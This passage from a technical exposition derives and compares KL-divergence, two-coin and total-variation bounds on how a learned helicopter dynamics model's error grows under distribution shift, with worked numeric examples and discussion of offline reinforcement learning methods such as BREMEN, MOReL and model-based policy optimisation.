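Suppose x is drawn from either Q or P, and y is then generated from x by the same rule, possibly a random one, in both cases. The KL divergence between the two joint distributions of (x, y) equals KL(Q||P), by the chain rule, because the rule for y given x is shared. The chain rule also lets us write this joint divergence as the divergence between the two distributions of y plus the average divergence between the distributions of x given y, which cannot be negative. The divergence between the distributions of y is therefore at most KL(Q||P). *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit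 Learning* (2022) states both the chain rule and this consequence compactly.

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives a family of change-of-measure inequalities by setting y to 1 if some event happens and 0 if it does not. The event could be that the model misplaces the helicopter by more than a centimetre. Q and P then reduce to two Bernoulli distributions, whose parameters are the probabilities of that error in deployment and in training.

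A graded loss needs one more trick, which Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, used for bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if u is at most ℓ(x). At a point with loss 0.3 this happens 30 per cent of the time, so over all points y equals 1 with probability E_Q[ℓ] in deployment and E_P[ℓ] in training. Write

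kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

for the KL divergence between a coin of bias a and a coin of bias b. The data-processing inequality then reads

kl(E_Q[ℓ], E_P[ℓ]) ≤ KL(Q||P)

Given a training error and a value of KL(Q||P), an engineer finds the largest deployment error that satisfies this, for example by bisection. With a divergence of 0.1 nats the two bounds compare as follows:

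| Training error under P | Square-root bound on the error under Q | Two-coin bound on the error under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.324 | 0.257 |
| 0.01 | 0.234 | 0.081 |
| 0.001 | 0.225 | 0.038 |
| 0.0001 | 0.224 | 0.023 |

As the fit improves, the square-root bound stalls at 0.224 while the two-coin bound keeps falling. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality shows where the difference comes from. For a loss between 0 and 1, the curve e^(cℓ) lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so E_P[e^(cℓ)] is at most 1 + E_P[ℓ]·(e^c − 1). Hence, for every c > 0,

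E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(1 + E_P[ℓ]·(e^c − 1)))/c

Liu and colleagues state the KL inequality for events in this form, and the best choice of c recovers the two-coin bound exactly. The square-root bound comes from replacing the logarithm with c·E_P[ℓ] + c²/8. When the training error is zero, the logarithm vanishes but the c²/8 remains. Choosing σ more carefully hardly helps. If the loss is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is 0.1, but the smallest valid σ is about 0.33.

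Liu and colleagues also give a version that needs no search, by setting c = ln(1/E_P[ℓ]):

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2 − E_P[ℓ]))/ln(1/E_P[ℓ])

At a training error of 0.001 and a divergence of 0.1 nats, this gives 0.115, three times the exact solution, so the bisection is worth doing. The formula does show that, for a fixed shift, the guaranteed deployment error falls only like one over the logarithm of the inverse training error. Cutting the training error tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.0001, lowers the exact bound only from 0.038 to 0.023.

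In practice the training error is an estimate. If a fixed model has an average loss of 0.001 on a million independent pairs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error under P by 0.0024 with 95 per cent confidence. For a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the two-coin bound then limits the deployment error to 0.048.

For a yes-or-no loss, no bound that uses only the training error and the divergence can be tighter than the two-coin bound. In the earlier example, the expert visited a region 0.1 per cent of the time, the new controller visits it 20 per cent of the time, and the model is always wrong there. If the shift changes only how often the helicopter is in that region, KL(Q||P) is 0.88 nats. The square-root bound gives 0.665, while the two-coin bound gives 0.2, which is the actual deployment error. For graded losses the two-coin bound can be loose. A loss that equals 0.1 everywhere stays at 0.1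 under any shift, but the table allows it to rise to 0.257.

Liu and colleagues report no gain over the best earlier inequality for KL, and their improvements are for other divergences. For KL, they contribute a short proof and an explanation of why no tighter bound is available for events.

### Why KL(Q||P) and not KL(P||Q)

Applying the data-processing argument in the other order gives kl(E_P[ℓ], E_Q[ℓ]) ≤ KL(P||Q), which also limits the deployment error. If the training error is zero, this reversed inequality still permits a deployment error of 1 − e^(−KL(P||Q)). A finite KL(Q||P), however, forces the deployment error to be zero as well, because a loss that is zero almost everywhere under P is then also zero almost everywhere under Q. As the training error approaches zero, only the bound based on KL(Q||P) therefore approaches zero too.

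KL(Q||P) is large when deployment spends its time where training data are thin. In the region example it is 0.88 nats. If the expert had spent only one millionth of the time in the region instead of one thousandth, it would be 2.26. KL(P||Q) would go from 0.217 to 0.223, so it barely registers how little data the model had there. (If the expert had never been in the region, KL(Q||P) would be infinite, and the next section deals with that case.)

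KL(P||Q) is large when deployment rarely visits situations that are common in the training data. Suppose the new controller visits only half of the situations the expert flew through, in the same relative proportions. KL(P||Q) is then infinite, even though the model has plenty of data wherever it is used and its average error has at most doubled. KL(Q||P) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

A practical drawback of KL(Q||P) is that estimating it directly requires samples from deployment, because it is an average under Q, whereas KL(P||Q) is an average over situations the engineer has already recorded.

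### Two policies in the same system

Neither order is easy to compute for state-action occupancies, but for whole trajectories the problem becomes much simpler. Let β be the policy that collected the data and π the policy in use, both acting in the same system from the same distribution of starting states. As before, only the action probabilities survive in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

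KL(π trajectories || β trajectories) = Σ_{h=1..H} E_π[KL(π(· | s_h) || β(· | s_h))]

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the derivation line by line. The result is the counterpart of the chain rule for model error, with the policies in place of T* and T^.

The sum depends on T* only through the states that π visits. An engineer who knows both policies can fly π, compute the divergence between their action distributions at each state visited, and add up the results. The engineer can also cap the sum at H·δ without flying, by designing π so that the divergence is at most δ at every state.

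For example, suppose β is an autopilot that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each control, and π does the same but sets one control 0.02 higher on average. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal spread is half the squared difference of their means, measured in standard deviations, so each step contributes ½·(0.02/0.1)² = 0.02 nats. Over a 400-step hovering test this adds up to 8 nats, which is far too large for the square-root bound to be useful, even though a pilot might not notice the difference in control.

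### From trajectories to pooled occupancies

The bounds above use the divergence between pooled occupancies, which is never larger than the divergence between trajectories. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because picking a random step of a trajectory and reporting its state-action pair is the same rule for both policies, and its output follows Q under π and P under β. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves the corresponding fact for states, that counting the states along trajectories recovers the average state visitation. In the example, KL(Q||P) is therefore at most 8 nats.

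A little more care halves the figure. The pair at step h depends only on the first h choices of action, so at that step the divergence is at most 0.02·h. Averaged over 400 steps, this comes to about 4 nats. With discounting, the inspected moment comes after 1/(1 − γ) choices on average, and the same reasoning gives

KL(Q||P) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · E_Q[KL(π(· | s) || β(· | s))]

which is 2 nats for γ = 0.99. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) reaches the inequality by algebra. The chain rule splits KL(Q||P) into a divergence between state distributions and the average policy divergence on the right. The states met in use are a mixture: with weight 1 − γ they are starting states, which π and β share, and with weight γ they are successors of pairs drawn from Q or P. By convexity and data processing, the state part is then at most γ·KL(Q||P), and solving for KL(Q||P) gives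 the result.

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the square-root bound allows a gap of exactly 1 between training and deployment error, so it is vacuous. For a training error of 0.001, the two-coin bound still limits deployment error to 0.39, which is weak but informative.

By the chain rule, the divergence lost by pooling equals the average divergence between the two distributions over the rest of the trajectory, given the reported part. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives such a gap for policies that produce each action through several intermediate denoising steps. The divergence over full trajectories, including these steps, equals the divergence over the executed actions plus two non-negative terms, one for the states and one for the intermediate steps.

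The gap can be large. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) considers a system whose transitions do not depend on the action. Every policy then visits the same states equally often, however much the policies differ. If the helicopter were like that, KL(Q||P) would be the 0.02 nats of a single choice, a hundredth of what the discounted inequality allows, and the square-root bound would add only 0.1 to the training error. A real helicopter responds to its controls, but one that an autopilot keeps pulling back to the hover point probably lies between the two extremes, and the policies alone are not enough to determine where.

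Engineers often score a model against the recorded next state, so their loss depends on (s, a, s') and not just on (s, a). *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) proves that, under shared dynamics, the KL divergence over triples equals the KL divergence over pairs, again because T* cancels. If the dynamics had changed, the divergence over triples would include an extra term for the difference between the old and new transition laws.

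### Why KL is the usual choice

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) attribute the popularity of KL in a neighbouring field, the study of how much a learned model depends on its training sample, to its simplicity, interpretability and mathematical tractability. KL is tractable for dynamics models because the expected divergences at each step sum exactly to the divergence over the whole trajectory, whereas for total variation the sum is only an upper bound.

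The KL divergence between trajectories can also be written in terms of log loss. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) writes it as the expected log loss of β on the actions that π takes, minus the entropy of π at each step. An engineer who has recordings from a human pilot, and so no formula for β, can fit one by maximum likelihood, as with the dynamics model, and use it to score the new controller's actions. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the fitted β, which is least reliable for actions the pilot rarely took.

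The KL divergence between Gaussian policies has a closed form, even when their spreads differ. If π has the same mean as β and half its standard deviation, a one-dimensional control contributes 0.32 nats per step. If π has twice the standard deviation, it contributes 0.81. As one would expect from KL(Q||P), a controller that is more erratic than the recordings contributes more than one that is more precise by the same factor.

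These properties have made KL limits a common tool for keeping a policy near its data while it trains inside a learned model. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta et al., 2020) presents BREMEN, a method that fits an ensemble of neural networks to the recorded transitions and trains an initial policy to imitate the one that collected them. It then improves this policy in small steps on simulated trajectories. Each step may change the action distribution by at most δ in average KL, with the new policy as the first argument.

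Summing the KL divergences of such steps does not bound the total divergence, because KL has no triangle inequality. Matsushima and colleagues therefore convert to total variation, which has one. By Pinsker's inequality, each step moves the policy by at most √(δ/2) in total variation, so T steps move it by at most T·√(δ/2), on top of the error of the initial imitation. With δ = 0.01, the bound grows by 0.07 per step and becomes vacuous after about 14 steps, because total variation cannot exceed 1.

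The proof also assumes an idealised version of BREMEN that enforces the limit at every state. In practice, BREMEN limits an average over the states that the old policy visits inside the model, while the trajectory divergence averages over the states that the new policy visits in the real system. A policy could therefore meet the limit and still behave very differently in states that the simulations seldom reached.

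The method still learned successful policies on four simulated robots while changing the data-collecting policy only five to ten times, a setting in which competing methods often made no progress. It also did better than adding an explicit KL penalty to the training objective. These results are decent evidence for taking small steps from recorded behaviour, but the guarantee is too loose to explain them.

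## When the KL divergence is infinite or too large to help

Both the square-root bound and the two-coin bound need a finite KL(Q||P). Let U be a set of state-action pairs, for example all flight above 20 metres. Suppose the new controller is in U with probability q, and the expert was there with probability p. The data-processing inequality gives

KL(Q||P) ≥ q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

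As p falls to zero with q fixed, the first term grows without limit, while the second never drops below −q. At p = 0 the divergence is infinite, even if the new controller goes above 20 metres in only one step out of a million.

The growth is very slow, though. With q = 0.001 and p = 10^−100, the right-hand side is only 0.22 nats. An expert with that p will never enter U in practice, so the recordings look the same as those of an expert with p = 0. We therefore cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the divergence is finite, because that depends on how the data were generated. Comparing a sample of flights from Q with a sample from P does not help either. *Robust Generative Learning with Lipschitz-Regularized α-Divergences Allows Minimal Assumptions on Target Distributions* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that absolute continuity fails between two finite samples of continuous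 states, because they almost never share a point. This happens even if the same controller flew both sets.

KL(Q||P) can also be infinite when P has positive density everywhere, if Q has much heavier tails, as when P is Gaussian and Q has infinite variance. Rényi divergences of order above 1 are infinite whenever KL is.

### Controllers without noise

Suppose the data come from an autopilot that always takes the same action β(s) in state s. Gusts push it into a range of states, but the training distribution P contains only one action for each. If a new controller has a positive probability of visiting states where it acts differently, its distribution Q puts probability on state-action pairs that have none under P, so KL(Q||P) is infinite.

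More surprisingly, KL(Q||P) is also infinite in the reverse case, where the autopilot adds Gaussian noise to its controls and the new controller is deterministic. P then gives zero probability to any exact setting of the controls, including the one the new controller chooses. An infinite KL is pessimistic here, since the recordings contain actions on every side of the one the new controller takes. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) makes the same argument about learning algorithms. If an algorithm returns a single hypothesis for each data set and the hypotheses vary continuously with the data, the KL term in a standard bound is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

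The KL divergence is finite when there are finitely many actions and β gives each of them positive probability. For example, if β chooses uniformly at random among five actions a tenth of the time, every action has a probability of at least 0.02, so any policy's KL divergence from β is at most ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats per step. But a divergence that large makes the square-root bound vacuous after one step.

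The KL divergence between two Gaussian controllers with different means grows to infinity as their noise shrinks to zero. If both have noise σ and their means differ by m, each step adds m²/(2σ²) nats. For the earlier pair of autopilots, with m = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, this is 0.02 nats per step. It rises to 2 nats if both have noise 0.01, and to 200 nats at 0.001. The guarantee therefore gets worse as the autopilots become steadier, even though the average difference between their commands stays at 0.02.

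### Physics without noise

Noise-free physics does not make the shift divergence infinite as long as the actions are noisy, because T* cancels from the ratio of trajectory probabilities. If the controllers are noise-free too, P and Q lie on thin sets that can be very close without overlapping, and the divergence is then infinite. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same problem for inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, which can be geometrically close to the training inputs even though the two distributions have disjoint support.

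The prediction error KL(T*||T^) becomes infinite more easily. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system that moves the state up or down by c1 at random, and a model that has learned c2 instead. The KL divergence between them is infinite unless c1 and c2 are equal. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) concludes that KL cannot rank such models, since it is infinite whether the error is small or large.

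The KL divergence can be infinite even when the physics is partly random. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if two distributions lie on surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them, the KL divergence is infinite in both directions, however close the surfaces are. The exception is surfaces that align perfectly, but an arbitrarily small random perturbation destroys that alignment. This result may well apply to the helicopter. If each gust amounts to one force and one torque per step, the randomness in the 21-dimensional next state comes from only six numbers.

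When the next state lies on a lower-dimensional surface, engineers can still fit a model with Gaussian noise in all 21 dimensions by minimising log loss. But the entropy of T* is then minus infinity, so the KL divergence from T* to the model is infinite and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation.

### Growth with the horizon

A finite divergence can be just as useless. If two controllers have equal Gaussian noise and their means differ by one standard deviation, the divergence grows by 0.5 nats per step. When the loss is a score between 0 and 1 for a whole flight, the square-root bound adds √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over trajectories. After four steps, which is a fifth of a second of helicopter flight, the divergence is 2 nats and the bound adds 1. The bound is then vacuous, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

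Some of this is slack in the bound. The exact total variation between the two sets of four-step trajectories is 0.68, so a bound on the gap that used it would still be informative. But the two-coin bound also becomes vacuous soon after, when the divergence reaches the logarithm of the inverse training error. For a training error of 0.001, that is 6.9 nats, or 14 steps. To be informative about a 400-step flight, the two-coin bound would need a training error below e^−200.

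The KL divergence over H steps stays below 2 nats only if the offset m is below 2σ/√H, which is σ/10 for 400 steps. Optimising a controller that must stay this close to the old one gains little.

These numbers are large because a long sequence of recorded actions makes it easy to tell which controller produced it, even if the helicopter stays in familiar states. Pooling the steps into occupancies reduces this effect, but the discounted inequality still allows a divergence of up to 50 nats at γ = 0.99.

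### What an infinite value means

As Zhao's two opposite rules showed, the training data cannot rule out any error inside U if U has zero probability under P. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) states the corresponding requirement for learning from fixed data, that a finite-sample guarantee needs the data to cover the state-action pairs relevant to the target policy.

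The error in U can still be small when the KL divergence is infinite. The hovering model's input is the deviation from the hover point. Suppose the expert hovered at 10 metres and the new task is to hover at 30. The altitudes in the two tasks never overlap, so KL(Q||P) over raw states is infinite, but the divergence over the model's inputs can be zero. If the loss depends on the state only through those inputs, the engineer can use the smaller divergence in the bound.

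That step relies on an assumption about the physics. Near the ground, a helicopter's rotor pushes against a cushion of air, so the same controls produce more lift than they do higher up. An engineer who wanted to hover at one metre could not learn this from recordings made at 30 metres.

An infinite divergence also overstates how much can go wrong. If the loss is at most B and the new controller is in U with probability q, errors there add at most q·B to its average loss. For example, if it is in U on one step in a million, they add at most a millionth of B.

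### Noise while collecting data

The most direct fix is to add noise to the data-collecting controller so that every action has positive density. By the calculation above, the KL divergence over a 400-step flight is at most 2 nats if the noise is at least ten times the offset between the controllers. For an offset of m = 0.02, that means σ = 0.2. The new controller also needs noise of about the same size, because the divergence would be infinite again if it were deterministic.

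Noise can help for reasons that the KL divergence does not capture. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies imitation of a deterministic expert in a deterministic system. For some systems that are unstable without feedback, every algorithm that learns from the expert's trajectories makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. The learner's copy of the expert is slightly wrong, so its occupancy Q drifts off the expert's path. The usual coverage measures still give a perfect score, because the data come from the policy the learner is trying to match.

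The paper proves that adding noise of a fixed size to some of the expert's flights prevents the exponential growth of errors. The noise supplies data in the directions in which small errors get amplified, so the learner doesn't need to query the expert again. On a simulated running robot, imitators trained with enough noise performed as well as methods that do query the expert again.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noise with a scripted expert whose actions depend on its history. The noise improved performance in only some settings and could obscure what the expert was trying to do. This is less of a problem for a dynamics model, because the next state follows from the executed action whatever the expert intended. The main drawbacks for a dynamics model are rougher, more dangerous flights.

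### Some training data from deployment

Suppose a share α of the fitting data comes from deployment, so that the training distribution becomes P_α = α·Q + (1 − α)·P. It gives every set at least α times the probability that Q gives it. The density ratio dQ/dP_α is then at most 1/α, and

KL(Q||P_α) ≤ ln(1/α)

If a tenth of the training data comes from Q, the KL divergence of Q from the training mixture P_α is at most 2.3 nats, however far apart Q and P are. The square-root bound is still vacuous at that value. For a training error of 0.001 under P_α, the two-coin bound limits the deployment error to 0.43. Using the density ratio directly gives a much tighter bound of 0.01, because the ratio is at most 10.

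The drawback is that somebody has to fly the new controller before there is any guarantee about it. After that, a shift bound may be unnecessary, because with 100,000 deployment pairs held out from fitting, Hoeffding's inequality puts the deployment error within 0.0043 of the measured average with 95 per cent confidence. The data also cover only the controller that flew, so the next round of optimisation needs new data, which Ross and Bagnell's procedure provides.

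Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, analyse a different use of such data. They weight the deployment losses by α and the others by 1 − α, and their shift term is multiplied by 1 − α. Their divergence is KL(P||Q), which can also be infinite. When it is, the shift term stays infinite for any α below 1, and they use other divergences for that case.

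A mixture can also be used only in the proof, which requires no new data. *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions* (Aminian, Masiha and colleagues, 2022) compares both Q and P with a mixture of the two. When the mixture weights them equally, the average of their KL divergences from it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, which never exceeds ln 2. For a loss between 0 and 1, the shift gap is at most √(2·JS).

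If Q and P do not overlap at all, this gives 1.18, so the bound is finite but still vacuous. It is more useful when the excursion is small. If the new controller spends 1 per cent of its time in U and otherwise matches the expert, KL(Q||P) is infinite, but the bound on the gap is 0.083, compared with a true gap of at most 0.01.

### Noise on both distributions

Zhang, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Spread Divergence*, make KL finite by adding the same random noise to both distributions before comparing them. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, the divergence between two point masses a distance d apart becomes d²/(2τ²), which is 0.005 nats for d = 1 millimetre and τ = 1 centimetre. Gaussian noise never makes two different distributions identical, so the divergence is zero only if the originals match. *A Discrete-Time Variational Objective for Degenerate Diffusion and Equivalence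 to Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same construction to compare distributions that have no densities.

The noise level τ is hard to choose, because the divergence goes back to infinity as τ shrinks, and too much noise hides real differences between Q and P. A shift bound obtained this way also applies only to the noisy versions of Q and P. To extend it to Q and P themselves, the engineer has to assume that the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Adding noise then changes each average loss by at most L times the average size of the noise.

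For example, take two point masses one centimetre apart, a loss between 0 and 1, and L = 1 per metre. The best τ is about 5.6 centimetres, which bounds the shift gap by 0.18. But the smoothness assumption alone bounds the gap by 0.01, so the noise is only worth adding if another part of the analysis requires a KL divergence.

Chen and colleagues combine the two ideas by counting part of the gap between Q and P as distance moved and the rest as KL divergence, with the split chosen to make the total as small as possible. This total is finite whenever the deployment distribution has a finite mean distance from the origin. They tested generative models trained this way on several problems, including trajectories of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system whose long-run states settle on a fractal.

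### A floor on predicted probabilities

Putting a floor under the model's predicted probabilities bounds the KL prediction error but does not change KL(Q||P). Suppose the next state falls in one of K cells, and we replace the model T^ with (1 − c)·T^ plus c times the uniform distribution over the cells. Every cell then has a predicted probability of at least c/K, so KL(T*||T^) is at most ln(K/c) for the new model. Because this error is bounded, it can serve as the loss in a shift bound.

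With K = 1,000 and c = 0.01, the ceiling on the log ratio is 11.5 nats. But the model jumps to a random cell in one step out of a hundred, so a simulated flight of 400 steps has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one jump. Reducing c to 0.00001 lowers that chance to 0.4 per cent and raises the ceiling to 18.4 nats. In the guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove, the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest log ratio they allow, so the higher ceiling requires about 60 per cent more trajectories. The much lower chance of a jump is worth the extra data.

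The floor does not keep the KL divergence finite when the physics is noise-free and the space is continuous, because a distribution concentrated at a single point has an infinite KL divergence from any density. The engineer has to divide the space into cells first, and the model then does not predict where in the cell the helicopter is.

### Bounding the covered part and the exit separately

Let C be a set of pairs that the data cover well, and let Q_C be the deployment distribution restricted to C and rescaled. Then

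E_Q[ℓ] ≤ Q(C)·E_{Q_C}[ℓ] + B·(1 − Q(C))

The engineer applies the KL bound, or any other bound, to Q_C and assumes the error is at its ceiling B everywhere else. In the example with 1 per cent of the time in U, Q_C equals P, so a training error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.011. The original KL bound gave no useful limit on the error in this example.

This repair is the most useful one for a learned model, because the model itself can estimate the probability of leaving C. The flight stays in C, where the model is accurate, until its first exit. So if the model's total variation distance from T* is at most 0.0001 throughout C, its predicted probability of an exit within 400 steps is off by at most 0.04.

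*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses this split. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" if it can guarantee that the total variation between T* and T^ is below a threshold, and "unknown" otherwise. The model's prediction for an unknown pair may still be accurate, even though the detector can't guarantee it. The planner then uses a modified model in which every unknown pair leads to a halt state with a large penalty.

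For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy's return in the modified model exceeds its real return by at most the terms for the starting state and for errors on known pairs, however often the policy enters the unknown set. It can fall below the real return by up to those terms plus 200·E[γ^T], where T is the time at which the policy first enters the unknown set in the real system. This extra term is 73 if the policy enters at step 100 and 3.6 if it enters at step 400, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. The planner may therefore pass over a good policy because the data do not cover it.

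In tests on standard benchmarks, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and data set, against 5 for the best earlier method. Its theory is weaker than these results suggest for continuous systems. The detector has to certify a total variation that nobody can compute from the recordings, and the sample-size guarantee depends on the smallest non-zero probability with which the data collector visits a state, which is meaningful only when there are finitely many states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a newer kind of model and arrives at the same exit term. It assumes the largest possible error on the unknown set and ends each simulated flight that reaches it.

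An engineer can also try to keep the controller from leaving C. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that allowing only actions that are common in the data is not enough, because such an action can lead to a state from which every further action is rare. The method scores each state-action pair by the lowest data density the system will later pass through if it acts to keep that minimum as high as possible. A controller that keeps this score above a threshold stays in dense data for the whole trajectory.

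How much freedom this leaves the controller depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outwards unless the controller pushes it back. If the data come from random actions centred on zero, a new controller can remain in the densest region only very near the origin, but if they come from a noisy controller that stabilises the system, it can use most of that region. The score is learned from the same data as everything else, so it can also be wrong, and Kang and colleagues note that a model is not necessarily accurate where data are dense.

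## Total variation: a bound that is always finite

A controller that spends 1 per cent of its time outside the recorded region has an infinite KL divergence from the data, although errors out there can raise its average loss by only 0.01·B. Total variation gives that figure directly. For any loss between 0 and B,

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + B·TV(Q, P)

To prove it, write the shift gap as a sum over state-action pairs:

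E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = Σ_x (Q(x) − P(x))·ℓ(x)

Pairs where Q(x) is below P(x) can only lower the sum, so leaving them out gives an upper bound. The loss at the remaining pairs is at most B, so the gap is at most B times the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the set A where Q exceeds P. That sum is Q(A) − P(A), which equals the total variation, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under Q and P.

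The proof never divides by P(x), so Q need not be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Mao and Zhang (2024), in *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making*, define a family of divergences, each of which is the sum of a term for the region that P covers and a constant times the probability that Q gives to everything else. The constant is infinite for KL and ½ for total variation. In the 1 per cent example, the excursion contributes 0.005 to the total variation, and the matching shortfall inside the covered region contributes the other 0.005.

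*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on classifying people who change their behaviour in response to the classifier, uses the bound twice to compare a fitted model with the best one in its class. If T^ has the lowest training loss in its class, then under Q its loss is at most 2B·TV(Q, P) above the lowest in the class, even if the class doesn't contain T*. With an excursion of 1 per cent, refitting the same kind of model to deployment data could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.02·B.

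Constants vary between sources. Mohri's lecture slides, *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, multiply B by the L1 distance, which makes the shift term twice as large as necessary. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) bounds the error of a learned dynamics model under a new policy by μ + 2κ + 2ν, where μ is the model's error under a policy cloned from demonstrations and κ and ν are total variation distances that link the two policies' data. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, μ + κ + ν is also a valid bound.

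### The two costs

After the proof, Mohri asks "is this bound informative?" Often it isn't, because the shift term is added to the training error and a better fit does not reduce it. For the region where the expert spent 0.1 per cent of the time and the new controller spends 20 per cent, the total variation is 0.199. If a model is always wrong there and right elsewhere, the bound is 0.001 + 0.199 = 0.2, which is the exact deployment error. If a model has no error under P, the deployment error and the two-coin bound are both zero, but the total variation bound is still 0.199.

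No bound built only from the training error and the total variation can shrink to zero as the fit improves, when the total variation is above zero. Suppose the training error is e·B and the total variation is t, with e + t at most 1. Let P visit some region with probability e and Q visit it with probability e + t, and let the loss be B inside the region and 0 outside. The deployment error is then exactly (e + t)·B. When e is zero, training never reached the region and the deployment error is t·B, so the bound must be at least that large.

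The other drawback of total variation is that it cannot exceed 1. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that it equals 1 exactly when the two distributions put all their probability on sets that do not overlap. It does not matter how far apart those sets are. For example, if the commands of two noise-free autopilots always differ, the total variation between their action distributions is 1 whether the difference is 0.02 or a millionth of that.

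Noise keeps the total variation well below 1 only if its spread is large enough relative to the distance between the means. For two Gaussians with the same spread σ and means m apart, the total variation is 2Φ(m/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With m = 0.02, it is 0.08 for σ = 0.1, 0.68 for σ = 0.01, and almost exactly 1 for σ = 0.001. A total variation of 1 makes the bound vacuous, so it is no more useful to an engineer than an infinite KL.

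An engineer also cannot compute the distance by comparing recordings, because they almost never share a point and so their total variation is 1. It is more useful to work from the policies, which the engineer usually knows.

### How fast two policies drift apart

The argument uses a coupling, a way of drawing from two distributions together so that each draw separately has the right distribution. If two distributions have total variation ε, some coupling makes the two draws equal with probability 1 − ε. With that probability, it draws one value from the overlap of the distributions and uses it for both. Otherwise it draws the two values separately, each from the rest of its own distribution. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes the idea in terms of random seeds, where two policies given the same seed choose the same action for at least a fraction 1 − ε of seeds.

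Let β be the policy that collected the data and π the new one, and suppose their action distributions differ by at most ε in total variation at every state. Start two helicopters in the same state, subject them to the same gusts, and couple their actions. While the actions agree, the helicopters stay in the same state. The chance that they have agreed through all of the first t actions is at least (1 − ε)^t, so after t steps

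TV(states under π, states under β) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^t ≤ t·ε

because the probabilities of any event can differ only by the chance that the two helicopters have separated. Lobel and Parr track the same shrinking overlap for errors in the model. The argument works for a change in the physics too, with a gust that moves the two helicopters differently in place of an action. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses the pooled version for that case: if two transition laws differ by at most ε, the discounted state occupancies of one policy differ by at most γε/(1 − γ).

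The first disagreement always happens at a state that β reaches too. The chance of it can therefore be added up over β's own states, with the average disagreement at each step in place of the worst one. Weighting the steps by the discount gives

TV(Q, P) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · E_P[TV(π(· | s), β(· | s))]

This bound has the same form as the KL inequality for pooled occupancies, except that the average is under P instead of Q. An engineer who knows both policies can evaluate the right-hand side on the recorded states without flying the new controller.

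The total variation bound grows quickly with the number of steps when the policies differ a little everywhere. The two autopilots with σ = 0.1 and an offset of 0.02 have a total variation of 0.08 per step, and ten steps allow up to 0.56. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lists the general rule that the total variation over independent steps is at most the sum of the per-step values. KL also adds up over steps, but it grows with the square of the offset, and Pinsker's inequality takes the square root only after the summing. Ten steps at 0.02 nats come to 0.2 nats, so the total variation is at most 0.32. The exact distance between the ten-step trajectories is 0.25. For small, smooth differences, adding up KL first and converting afterwards gives a tighter bound.

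When the KL divergence per step is infinite, the coupling argument still bounds the total variation distance. Suppose π copies a noise-free autopilot but, with probability 0.001 at each step, does something the autopilot never does. After 400 steps, the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is at most 0.33.

### Model-based policy optimisation

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put both kinds of total variation into one guarantee. Let ε_m be the average total variation between T* and T^ over the states β visits, taken at the worst time step, and let ε_π be the largest total variation between π and β at any state. If the model simulates whole flights, then

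J(π) ≥ J^(π) − 2γ·r_max·(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4·r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)

If a new policy raises the predicted return by more than the subtracted terms, the real return rises as well.

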